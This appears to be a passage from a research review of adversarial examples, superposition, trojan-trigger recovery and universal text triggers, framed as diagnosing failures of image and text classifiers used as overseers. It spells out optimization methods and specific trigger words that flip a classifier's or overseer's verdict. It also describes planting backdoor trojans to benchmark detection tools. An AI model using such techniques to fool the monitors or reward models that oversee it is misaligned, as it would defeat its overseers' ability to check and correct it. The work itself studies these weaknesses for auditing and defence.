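Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights to help distinguish patterns in the data from accidents of the network. They measured how far an adversarial change moved the copies' average output, then divided by the typical distance between outputs for ordinary pictures of the two classes. A value of 1 means that the change moved the output as far as swapping in a real picture of the new class typically would. A value near 0 means that the change affected only the attacked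 network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.10 fell from 64.3% when each pixel could change by one step out of 255 to 39.6% at three steps, 14.5% at five and 0.2% at eight. The 0.10 cut-off is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous spectrum between bugs and data features. Still, the trend complicates any diagnostic that looks for the smallest change that flips a verdict, because the smallest changes were the most likely to be accidents.

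The two kinds of attack behave differently on three CIFAR-10 measurements. The right-hand column shows attacks built not to transfer, using Nakkiran's method.

| Measurement | Ordinary attack | Attack built not to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Also fools a newly trained network (Nakkiran) | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy of a new network trained on the fixed-rule pictures (Crawford and colleagues) | 33.4% | 7.8% |
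| Altered picture keeps its new label after random crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts (Crawford and colleagues) | 95.1% | 3.9% |

In the last test, 85.7% of the pictures in the right-hand column went back to their original label.

### Shapes that appear when perturbations are averaged

If attacks on different networks share a component that comes from the data, averaging the attacks should make it clearer, because accidents of individual networks would tend to cancel out. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 270 image classifiers and 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. The team made ten copies of each photograph with slight random noise, attacked every copy on every network, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph.

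A perturbation from one network looked like noise, but the average across networks often showed the outline of the object in the photograph, such as a shark, with its pixel values reversed. Adding this average to the photograph reduces the contrast of the object's features. Menn and colleagues showed the averaged perturbations, without the photographs, to groups of twelve people and asked them to choose among 20 classes. For one of the attacks, people chose the class of the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing. A network not used to make the perturbations correctly classified 56.0% of the averages and 5.5% of the perturbations from a single network.

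The averaged perturbations also caused more errors. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the unaltered photographs correctly. After Menn and colleagues scaled all the perturbations to the same size, those from a single network reduced accuracy to 63.3%, and the averages reduced it to 13.2%. Across three attacks, the part of the average inside the object's outline reduced accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%. The part outside covered a larger area but reduced accuracy only to between 60.6% and 69.0%.

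So the networks relied mainly on the object and, to a lesser extent, on its surroundings. But the method finds what 270 networks have in common, while an auditor usually wants to know about a single network. Averaging would remove a shortcut that only that network had learned.

When Menn and colleagues aimed the attack at a particular class, they got readable averages only for closely related classes. Turning a hen into a cock enlarged and reddened its crest, and turning a Siamese cat into a tiger made its fur more orange and its stripes stronger. For a change as large as car to snake, different networks made different alterations, which cancelled out in the average. Menn and colleagues suggest that these hidden shapes partly explain why networks can learn from mislabelled perturbed pictures. If they are right, some of the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues called incomprehensible are ordinary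 visual features hidden by noise.

### Superposition and interference

Other researchers look for the cause in how networks store features. A network layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When most features were present in most inputs, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

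Take a regular pentagon, with five directions of length 1 set 72° apart, and let a₁ to a₅ be the strengths of the features in an input. The network reads feature 1 by projecting its two numbers onto direction 1, which gives

reading = a₁ + 0.31a₂ − 0.81a₃ − 0.81a₄ + 0.31a₅.

Every term after a₁ is interference. Suppose an overseer flags an input when this reading exceeds 0.4. Feature 2 alone, at its full strength of 1, gives only 0.31, so the overseer correctly doesn't flag it. But features 2 and 5 together, each at 0.7, give 0.43, so the overseer flags an input that doesn't contain feature 1. If each feature independently appears in 10% of inputs, those two appear together in only 1%, so ordinary testing would rarely show a problem that an optimizer would find quickly.

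In larger networks, each contribution can be far smaller. If 100 features each overlap the target direction by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading, although each feature adds only 0.005. Elhage and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might work like this.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Making networks more robust through adversarial training, which mixes attacked examples into the training data, also reduced superposition. For a real image classifier, ResNet18, they could only test the effect of robustness on superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, networks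 that try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. These rebuilt the activations of robust classifiers more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They acknowledge that this doesn't show how much superposition contributes to real networks' vulnerability to attack.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a study first released in 2025, went further and predicted the attack itself. In their toy task, each class has its own group of input numbers, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. They could therefore recompute the right answer after any change and count only attacks that left it unaltered. If W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_s and w_t are the directions the network reads for the original and target classes, the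 most efficient attack is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

Attacks found by ordinary optimization pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, so that nothing needed to overlap, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

Stevinson and colleagues also tested vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, on four datasets, after adding a narrow layer just before the output. One attack that changed a network's classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". An auditor who treated everything the attack changed as a cue might conclude that the network recognizes cars partly by their resemblance to ships. The overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well when CIFAR-10's ten classes shared two dimensions (a correlation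 of 0.89) and poorly when they had ten (0.16). The two-dimensional network isn't a realistic classifier, since it classified only 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. But in networks without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

These results don't establish that more superposition always means more vulnerability. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated how many features networks represent per neuron and found that adversarial training sometimes increased this number while making the network more robust. The number rose when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, and fell when the task was complex or capacity was limited. Gorton and Lewis also found that some robust toy networks were harder to attack than their level of superposition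 would suggest. How the overlapping directions are arranged probably matters more than how many features share the space.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The two accounts mostly answer different questions, and both can be true of the same perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues ask whether the pattern an attack alters predicts the label in the data. The superposition account explains how a small change to many features can have a large effect inside the network. Stevinson and colleagues argue that interference can cause vulnerability on its own, but that vulnerability can also arise without it. They present interference as a complement to the other explanations.

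The two accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, it depends on the feature and on which changes count as small. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it overlaps with directions that matter to the decision. The mislabelled-picture experiment doesn't settle this, because Gorton and Lewis offer another explanation for it. They suggest that attacks activate interfering combinations of useful circuits, from which a new network can still learn.

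Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the accounts. Elimadi gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, intended to stand for robust and non-robust features, and found that adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak ones. With fewer features left to store, superposition fell. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack could make changes several times larger than a weak feature's maximum value. The networks were also trained to reconstruct their inputs, not to predict labels, so the weak features weren't predictive patterns in Ilyas's sense.

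Interference is harder to classify for diagnosis. The features involved may be real patterns that were useful for the network to learn, but their influence on this verdict is a side effect that ordinary inputs seldom trigger.

### Telling them apart for a given overseer

The most direct check is to retrain the overseer from different random starting weights and apply the same changes to the copies. If the copies' verdicts don't flip, the changes probably exploit an accident of the original. Flipped verdicts are less conclusive. When Stevinson and colleagues trained toy networks on uncorrelated features, each network had a different arrangement of feature directions, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features were strongly correlated, the arrangements were nearly the same and 98% transferred, although every one of these attacks exploited interference. So transfer shows that networks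 share a weakness, but not that they rely on the altered features in ordinary use.

An auditor who can't retrain a commercial reward model could try the change on other reward models trained on similar preferences. If the change didn't work on them, the result would be harder to interpret than a failure on a retrained copy, since the models also differ in design and data. Researchers can run a similar check on text classifiers by testing one model's trigger words on another.

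An auditor could also adapt the mislabelling experiment to an AI-text detector. The auditor would alter human documents until the detector classified them as machine-written, and machine documents until it classified them as human, then label each document with the new verdict and train a second detector on the result. The visible content of every document would now point to the wrong label. If the second detector scored above 50% on ordinary documents, the alterations must have carried something that helps to separate human from machine text. A score below 50% would be ambiguous, because the visible content might simply have been easier to learn.

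Checking whether a flip survives irrelevant variation takes less compute, since it needs no new training. Crawford and colleagues used the same random crops and colour shifts that were used to train the classifier, and they warn that the result depends on that choice. The equivalent for text would be harmless edits that the overseer has already learned to ignore. If almost any of these edits restores the original verdict, the optimized change probably exploits an accident of the network.

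With access to the overseer's activations, an auditor can also look for the unusual combinations of features that interference requires. In ResNet18's last stage, Gorton and Lewis counted about 126 active features on a normal picture and 351 after a strong, many-step attack. A weaker, single-step attack gave 128, so a normal count doesn't rule out an accident of the network. The same concern applies to learned directions inside a network.

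Even if a change passes these checks, the auditor still has to test the altered pattern on ordinary inputs. In the pentagon example, the optimizer used feature 2 to produce a flag, but removing that feature from ordinary inputs would change very few flags.

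## Can optimized image changes be made readable, and do they find planted flaws?

Searching through an image generator produces changes that people can name more easily than pixel noise, but these changes can be misleading. If every possible result looks like an object, the search will return an object even when something else about the image flips the verdict. To measure how often people read such images correctly, researchers train a known flaw into a classifier and check whether the search results help people find it.

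### Optimizing a patch through an image generator

In their 2021 work, Casper and colleagues attacked ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, with the help of BigGAN, a generator that produces realistic images of ImageNet classes. Their most successful method looks for a trigger, in this case a small square patch that makes the classifier choose a target class on many photographs. It works like this:

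1. The generator produces a patch.
2. A program distorts the patch at random, for example by blurring or rotating it, and pastes it at a random place in a photograph, where it covers up to a sixteenth of the image.
3. The optimizer adjusts activations inside the generator to raise the classifier's probability for the target class.
4. The program repeats this with other photographs, distortions and positions.

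Write δ for the adjustment to the generator and C for the classifier. Let A(x, δ, t, l) be photograph x with the patch pasted in at location l after distortion t. The search solves

min over δ: E[L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R(A(x, δ, t, l))],

where E averages over photographs, distortions and locations. The loss L falls as the classifier's probability for the target class y rises, and R penalizes fine-grained noise. The optimizer has no control over x, t or l, so it can't exploit a quirk of one photograph or one position.

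A patch for "fly" that shows a fly would reveal nothing new, so Casper and colleagues added optional penalties that push the patch to look realistic and to resemble some class other than the target. The penalties worked imperfectly. People and the network both identified one "pufferfish" patch as a crane, but it also had some of a pufferfish's colouring and patterning. The crane's finer details may fade when the patch shrinks to fit into a photograph, in which case the pufferfish pattern would be what causes the network's answer, and someone who named the cue "crane" would be wrong.

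The patches had a far stronger effect on the classifier than ordinary pictures did. When the team pasted in natural images of the target class at the same size, the classifier's mean confidence in that class was only 0.0024. The team also printed the ten best of 100 optimized patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects, such as a banana and a backpack. The effect survived printing but varied a lot, with a mean confidence in the target class of 0.312 and a standard deviation of 0.318. Since real pictures of the target had so little effect, the patches may not work through their readable content.

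### Testing the guess by pasting in a photograph

The paste test checks the readable content on its own. In the best-known example, Casper and colleagues optimized patches to make the classifier label bees as flies. A patch optimized pixel by pixel was a fine-grained pattern with no recognizable objects, but patches made through the generator contained coloured circles. This suggested the network treats a bee plus colourful balls as a fly. The researchers then pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, and the verdict went from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%.

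They tried this with four pairs of classes. For each pair, they optimized several patches, looked for a motif that resembled a real object, and pasted photographs of that object into 50 images of the source class. One of the successful tests used a blue object to get Indian elephants classified as African elephants. The attempt to get traffic lights classified as flies failed. They tried at most ten photographs for each of the other three pairs.

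The published confidences come from the six images out of 50 on which each insertion worked best. They show that the predicted mistake can happen, but not how often, and Casper and colleagues call the evaluation a proof of concept.

One advantage of the search is that a patch optimized on photographs of bees can expose a feature that matters only when a bee is present. Images optimized to activate the "fly" output alone showed little sign of traffic lights, and the images for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant".

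### Optimized changes to faces

A patch is a single change optimized to work on many photographs, while counterfactual methods edit one image at a time. Most experiments with these methods use CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "young".

Jeanneret's method, ACE, optimizes pixels but passes the image through a filter before the classifier receives it. The filter adds some noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. Fine adversarial noise mostly disappears along the way, so the search has to make changes that survive. For an original image x and a new label y′, it solves

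min over x′: L(F(x′), y′) + λ d(x′, x),

where F is the filter and d a distance. Afterwards, ACE finds the region that changed most and restores the original image everywhere else. The choice of distance again affects the result: Manhattan distance gave more local edits and Euclidean distance broader ones.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, optimize the generator's input instead. They find a latent code z from which the generator G approximately reproduces the photograph, then repeat the update

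z ← z + η ∇f(G(z)),

where f is the classifier's score, η is the step size, and the gradient is taken with respect to z. For a face that scores below 0.5, the search stops once the score reaches 0.75. For the others it runs downwards to 0.25. There is no penalty on distance, so the edit stays close to the original only because the search starts there and stops early.

They also automate the naming of what changed. For each labelled attribute, such as lipstick or arched eyebrows, a separate model predicts how strongly the attribute is present, and the attribute's importance is how much that prediction changes between the original and the edited face. This method can only report attributes that have labels. One edit for a gender classifier visibly shortened a person's hair, but this was not reflected in the scores because CelebA has no label for hair length.

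The two methods also differ in how they were tested. Jeanneret measured how often the edits flipped the verdict, how realistic they looked, how similar the face remained and how many attributes changed. The flip rate was at least 95% on faces and traffic scenes, but between 47% and 97% on three pairs of ImageNet classes. Goldwasser and Hooker mostly inspected the images and compared them with the attribute scores. They wanted a method that is easy to implement and didn't benchmark it widely. None of these measures shows whether the classifier relies on the feature a person would name.

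Jeanneret tested some edits with a few staged photographs. Many edits from "young" to "old" added a frown, so the team photographed one person with and without a frown, and the classifier's verdict changed as predicted. Other edits suggested that the classifier treats high cheekbones as smiling. It labeled a person with high cheekbones as smiling when they weren't, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. Like the paste test, these checks reproduce the named change without the generator, although on very few people.

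### Whether the readable feature comes from the classifier or the generator

A generator learns which features occur together in its training images, and this can put features into an edit that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier's score equals the strength of a smile, a, and doesn't depend on make-up, b. The generator has two controls, u and v, and produces

a = u, b = 2u + v.

Raising u adds a smile and a lot of make-up, perhaps because the two went together in the training photographs. The score depends only on u, so a gradient step changes (u, v) by (1, 0), which changes the face by 1 in smile and 2 in make-up. Someone comparing the two faces would mostly notice the make-up and might conclude that the classifier relies on it.

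The generator could have changed the smile alone, with u up by 1 and v down by 2, but the gradient doesn't push the search that way. In general, for a linear generator x = Gz and a linear classifier with weights w, a step of size η changes the image by ηGGᵀw, so the visible edit depends on the generator as well as the classifier. In this example, a penalty on the total change to the image, like the one in ACE, would favour changing only the smile. The penalty doesn't help when the generator can't separate the two features.

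Casper and colleagues raised a related worry that their patches might work through "hidden motifs" rather than anything a person notices. A successful paste test addresses both concerns fairly well. Neither an optimizer nor the generator altered the photograph of the traffic light, so it can't contain a hidden pattern tuned to this classifier. Something about a real traffic light changed the verdict from bee to fly. In the smile example, adding real make-up to an unsmiling face would leave the score unchanged and expose the misreading.

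But the test doesn't show whether the traffic light works because of its coloured lamps, dark casing or straight edges, or because it covers part of the picture. A placebo edit, such as pasting in a dark box of the same size without the lamps, would help separate these. Trying several photographs and reporting the best images also makes some success likely by chance, so an auditor needs to know how often unrelated photographs of the same size cause the same mistake.

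A failed paste test is hard to interpret too, because the person may have named the motif badly or picked an unusual photograph. The test also can't help with cues that the search missed because BigGAN can't produce them, or with cues that nobody can cut out and paste, such as the lighting of a whole scene. Even a clear success doesn't establish reliance, because few photographs of bees contain traffic lights.

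### Letting a program choose the photographs

The paste test depends on a person to spot the motif and find suitable photographs. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, automated both steps with a method called SNAFUE, short for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings". An embedding here is the list of activations that an image produces in the classifier's second-to-last layer. The method has four steps:

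1. Optimize ten patches through a generator, as in the 2021 work.
2. Compute the embeddings of these patches and of 265,457 small natural images.
3. Select the 300 natural images whose embeddings are most similar to those of the optimized patches, leaving out any for which the target class is among the classifier's top ten guesses.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target class the most.

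SNAFUE uses the optimized patches only to guide its search, and it returns real photographs that have already passed a paste test. People still have to identify what the photographs have in common. SNAFUE found working photographs for all nine successful ImageNet paste attacks that the team knew of, and in most cases the photographs showed features similar to those that people had identified.

In a larger test, the team ran SNAFUE on 5,000 pairs of classes that the classifier tended to confuse. Of the 50,000 photographs it selected, 6.9% caused the intended mistake at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from the centres of target-class images and screened equally strictly. Some of the selected photographs revealed plausible biases in the training data. Pictures of cats made the classifier mistake envelopes for cartons, and pictures of young children made it mistake tandem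 bicycles for tricycles.

SNAFUE did much worse on unrelated classes. When the team tried to make the classifier mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 selected photographs worked at least half the time. The optimized patches usually worked on these pairs, which suggests that much of their effect came from something natural photographs don't contain, or at least something SNAFUE couldn't find.

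Some of the successful sets were also hard to name. The photographs that changed the label from one dog breed to another showed a mix of brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and it wasn't clear which of these mattered. In another case, the photographs that changed the label from hippopotamus to Indian elephant showed African elephants, which the filter for the target class had failed to remove.

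### A benchmark of twelve planted flaws

When a flaw arises naturally, nobody can be sure that people have identified it correctly. In a 2023 study, Casper and colleagues therefore planted 12 trojans, flaws that each link a particular trigger to a wrong class, in a ResNet50 classifier. Researchers have since likewise injected known biases into reward models to count how many a search recovers.

The team retrained the classifier briefly on data containing a few altered examples. For each patch or style trojan, they added the trigger to about one image in 3,000 and changed its label. For each natural-feature trojan, they only changed the labels of images that already contained the object, about one in 1,500. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points. There were four trojans of each type:

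| Type | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn in another image's style | A jellybean style makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | 82.0–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that is already in the photograph | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 30.8–42.8% |

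The team then tried to reconstruct the triggers with nine methods. Four were forms of feature visualization, which optimizes an image to strongly activate a chosen neuron. Two were an ordinary adversarial patch and TABOR, a tool designed to recover trojan triggers. The other three were the 2021 generator method, a new version of it that retrains the generator to produce a range of patches, and SNAFUE. The team generated 100 images per trojan with each method and kept the ten with the best optimization scores.

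One thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For every trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options were moderately hard to rule out, and often resembled the real trigger in colour or meaning.

No single method led participants to the trigger more than half the time overall. SNAFUE, the two generator methods, and one kind of feature visualization did best on average, while TABOR and the visualizations based on a different image encoding did worst. The group that saw images from every method did slightly better than any other, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Casper and colleagues think combining methods may help because each tends to produce certain kinds of image, and it's hard to predict which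 will suit a given trojan.

All nine methods failed on style triggers. This makes sense for the patch-based methods, because they look for something local and a style covers the whole image. A method can also miss a trigger that is among its candidates. When the team added the four true patch triggers to SNAFUE's collection of natural images, SNAFUE returned the right one in its top ten in only two cases.

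The multiple-choice format may make some methods look more effective than they are. TABOR's images looked essentially like noise, but a participant forced to choose might still pick the right answer because its colours happened to be the closest. The methods were also given the class the trojan produced, which an auditor might not know.

Casper and colleagues add that planted flaws may be much easier to find than natural ones, because planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response. If so, these success rates overstate how well the tools would work in real audits. Casper and colleagues also caution that they tested only 12 trojans and that the results may depend on the survey's design, so a poor score isn't strong evidence that a tool is useless.

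Searching for the trigger still compared well with attribution, a more common approach that highlights the parts of an image that contributed to a verdict. The team tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch trigger, and most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did.

The team then turned the benchmark into a contest. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the featured entries set a new record, but that helping people diagnose trojans reliably "remains challenging".

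### Newer tests with planted shortcuts

Trojans are rare by design, but more recent tests plant shortcuts that appear in most of the training data, which is closer to how the X-ray classifier picked up the hospital marker. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) added something like a copyright tag to the corner of CelebA portraits so that it correlated with smiling. They trained a classifier on these images and compared four diffusion-based counterfactual methods: ACE, DiME, FastDiME and their own, SCE.

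They recorded how often each method flipped the verdict, then checked whether the flips carried over to a second network trained to imitate the classifier from different starting weights. They also tested whether the edits helped to repair the classifier. In the repair, a simulated user who knows the right answers picks out edits that changed only the shortcut, adds them to the training data under their original labels, and retrains the classifier. The gain is the share of errors this removes on test images without the planted correlation:

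gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error rate before.

| Method | Edits that flipped the verdict | Flips that carried over to the imitation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.25% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% |

DiME shows that a high flip rate can mean little. It reversed most verdicts, but nearly nine in ten of those flips failed on the imitation, and the repair removed almost no errors. Bender and colleagues argue that restricting a search to realistic images doesn't rule out adversarial examples, because a classifier's score can vary erratically among realistic images too.

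SCE tries to avoid such accidents by computing its gradients on a smoothed imitation of the classifier. It also limits how much of the image changes and pushes successive edits of the same image to differ. The team tested these parts on synthetic pictures of squares, where the planted shortcut was the brightness of the background. Without smoothing, SCE flipped only 2% of verdicts. Removing the diffusion model affected more than the edits' appearance. SCE still flipped 48.5% of verdicts, but the share of flips that carried over fell from 96.1% to 41.4%, and the gain fell from 93.4% to 32.8%.

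*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared this kind of repair with several alternatives on classifiers with planted shortcuts and little data. The repair improved performance on new data more consistently than the alternatives. Bender also helped invent the repair method, so this isn't a fully independent check.

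*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) weakens the case for judging edits by whether they carry over. Bender and colleagues point out that an adversarial pattern can fool both the classifier and its imitations. They planted a link between hair colour and sex in another set of portraits. In a single run, 96.5% of SCE's flips carried over, but the gain was only 23.4%, and SCE often painted unnatural masks and textures onto the faces. Their new method, DiDAE, had a lower carry-over rate of 82.7% but an average gain of 35.5%.

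DiDAE edits images using a dictionary of directions in a vision model's internal representation, instead of optimizing each image. Many of these directions correspond to something visible. For each photograph, DiDAE sets the value along one direction to the highest or lowest found in real data and decodes the result into an image. It then runs the actual classifier on that image and counts a verified flip only if the verdict changes and the value along the intended direction moved. Ranking the directions by verified flips gives a short list of cues the classifier may rely on.

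One test used a classifier that tells fireboats from lifeboats, whose training photographs Bender and colleagues had filtered so that a jet of water became a shortcut. The water jet ranked first. A linear approximation of the classifier predicted 444 flips for it, of which 109 occurred in the decoded images and 92 were verified. The direction with the next most predicted flips, 309, had only four verified ones. In a synthetic test with pictures of numbers, the planted shortcut and the correct cue took the top two places among about 1,000 directions, and no other direction had any verified flips.

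The water-jet test was easier than a real audit because the team used the dictionary's water-jet direction to select the training photographs, which guaranteed that the dictionary had a direction for the flaw. A natural shortcut may be spread over several directions or missing from the dictionary.

The repair gave some separate evidence that the ranking was right. If the classifier had relied on the water jet to recognize fireboats, fixing this should mainly help with photographs that have no jet. Bender and colleagues corrected the classifier's reliance on the jet and on two other directions they judged to be shortcuts. Accuracy on photographs without a jet rose from 93.4% to 98.1%, while accuracy on those with one rose only from 98.8% to 99.3%.

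They also ran DiDAE on a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars and has no planted flaw. DiDAE ranked one legitimate cue first and a direction automatically labeled "tracks" second. That label suggests that the classifier relies on rails, but the decoded images showed a more specific cue, a central view down a receding track. These images often contained no railway car, and the classifier still called them freight cars.

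## What do trigger words and controlled edits show about text classifiers?

In natural language inference, the sentence-pair task in MNLI, a classifier labels the relation between a first sentence, the premise, and a second, the hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The task is convenient for comparing ways of finding shortcuts because researchers had already identified several from statistics on its datasets. One way is to optimize a word to flip as many verdicts as possible when added to the text. Another is to choose a suspected cue, edit it out of real sentences and see whether the verdict changes. Both methods show that classifiers associate negation with contradiction, but only editing has exposed their tendency to infer entailment from words the two sentences share.

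### Searching for one word that works everywhere

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for triggers that would push almost any text towards a chosen verdict. Write x for a text, t for the trigger, and t; x for the text with the trigger placed in front. For a target label y, they solve

min over t: E[L(y, f(t; x))],

where E averages over texts from the dataset and L is the loss for the target label. As with the image patches, averaging discourages the search from exploiting the quirks of one input.

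An optimizer can't adjust a word slightly, as it can a pixel. It can adjust the vector that represents the word inside the network, but the adjusted vector usually matches no real word. The search therefore uses gradients only to shortlist replacements:

1. Put a placeholder such as "the" in front of every text in a batch.
2. Compute the gradient ∇L of the average loss with respect to the placeholder's vector e.
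3. For every word in the vocabulary, with vector e′, estimate how much swapping it in would change the loss: (e′ − e) · ∇L.
4. Run the classifier on the most promising candidates and keep the one with the lowest actual loss.
5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops changing.

The estimate in step 3 is a linear approximation of the loss, which is inaccurate for large jumps between words, so step 4 checks the estimate.

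The team applied this to SNLI, a predecessor of MNLI, and added a single word before the hypothesis. They ran the search on two classifiers together and kept a third out of the search for testing. Adding "nobody" made one of the two, Decomposable Attention, label 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions, and its accuracy on those pairs fell from 89.46% to 0.15%. The third classifier's accuracy fell from 90.88% to 0.50%. Adding "championship" instead made Decomposable Attention label 98.40% of entailment pairs as neutral.

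### Whether the triggers match patterns in the data

To see where these words came from, Wallace and colleagues computed their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

PMI(word, class) = log [p(word, class) / (p(word) p(class))].

A word that appears with a class three times as often as chance would predict has a PMI of log 3. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in the hypotheses, and all ten contradiction triggers that the team listed, including "sleeping", "cats" and "aliens", ranked above the 97th percentile. Triggers for the other labels had high PMI less consistently. The entailment trigger "conspicuous" was at the 22nd percentile, and the neutral trigger "adoptive" was at the 27th.

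The team also used words with high PMI as triggers, without any optimization. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" cut Decomposable Attention's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77% respectively. For this task, choosing triggers by counting words worked nearly as well as searching for them with gradients. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) reports a similar result for a classifier of unfair contract terms, although there the words chosen by association worked less well than optimized ones.

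The search can also work without the data. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, first optimized strings of words that the classifier would confidently assign to a class, then searched for triggers on those artificial texts. The top trigger was again "nobody", which cut one classifier's accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 0.06%. The method worked just as well when the artificial texts contained only hypotheses. This fits earlier findings, cited in the paper, that a classifier can reach 67% accuracy on SNLI without seeing the premise. An auditor who has an overseer but not its training data might therefore learn something about the data from triggers.

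Not every flip is a mistake, though. Putting "nobody" or "no" before a hypothesis makes it ungrammatical, and a person might reasonably read the result as a denial. "Tv" is better evidence of a shortcut, because it is hard to see how adding it could turn an entailment into a contradiction.

The problem is more obvious in sentiment analysis. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues ran the 2019 search on a film-review classifier in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) and got "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. These words express a negative opinion, so the search had found what the classifier was supposed to detect. Wallace and colleagues had avoided such results by banning a list of sentiment words, and their search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Whoever writes the ban has to decide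 which cues are legitimate, because the search can't distinguish them from the others.

### A shortcut that no fixed word can expose

Triggers rarely turned other verdicts into entailment. The five best triggers for entailment pairs lowered the three classifiers' accuracy by about 89 or 90 percentage points on average. The five best for contradiction pairs lowered it by only 8 to 19 points, and most of the new errors were neutral verdicts. "Joyously" even reduced the share of contradiction pairs that Decomposable Attention called entailment, from 5.10% to 0.03%.

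Wallace and colleagues suspected that classifiers do have a shortcut for entailment, which is to choose that label when the two sentences share many words, but that a fixed trigger can't use it. For example, every word of the hypothesis "The witness thanked the judge" is in the premise "The judge thanked the witness after the trial", so a classifier that relies on overlap will wrongly call this pair entailment.

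To exploit the same reliance on word overlap in another pair, an optimizer would have to add words from that pair's premise. A universal trigger has to be the same for every pair, and most words are absent from most premises, so the trigger usually lowers the overlap. For example, if three of a hypothesis's six words appear in the premise, adding an absent word lowers the share from 3/6 to 3/7. A better optimizer wouldn't help, because the search only considers fixed additions.

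Singla and colleagues found the same asymmetry. Their best triggers for turning contradiction into entailment lowered one classifier's accuracy on contradiction pairs only from 79% to about 65%. They suggested a different explanation, that a class with fewer artefacts in its data is harder to attack. If so, a failed search for triggers would be reassuring, because it would suggest that the classifier had few artefacts to rely on for that class.

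Later results on other models favour the overlap explanation. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested their MNLI classifiers on HANS, a dataset designed to catch reliance on overlap. On pairs like the judge and the witness, where the words match but the hypothesis doesn't follow, BERT was right only 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%. When the hypothesis repeated an unbroken stretch of the premise without following from it, accuracy was 1.4% and 30.2%. These results don't prove what the 2019 classifiers relied on, because they come from different models. But they show that a classifier can rely strongly on overlap in this task, and that failing to find a trigger for overlap isn't evidence that a classifier doesn't use it.

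### Triggers for reading comprehension

Word associations explain much less in SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose a wrong answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for "where" questions. They placed it before the paragraph and optimized the words around it so that the model would select it whatever the paragraph was about.

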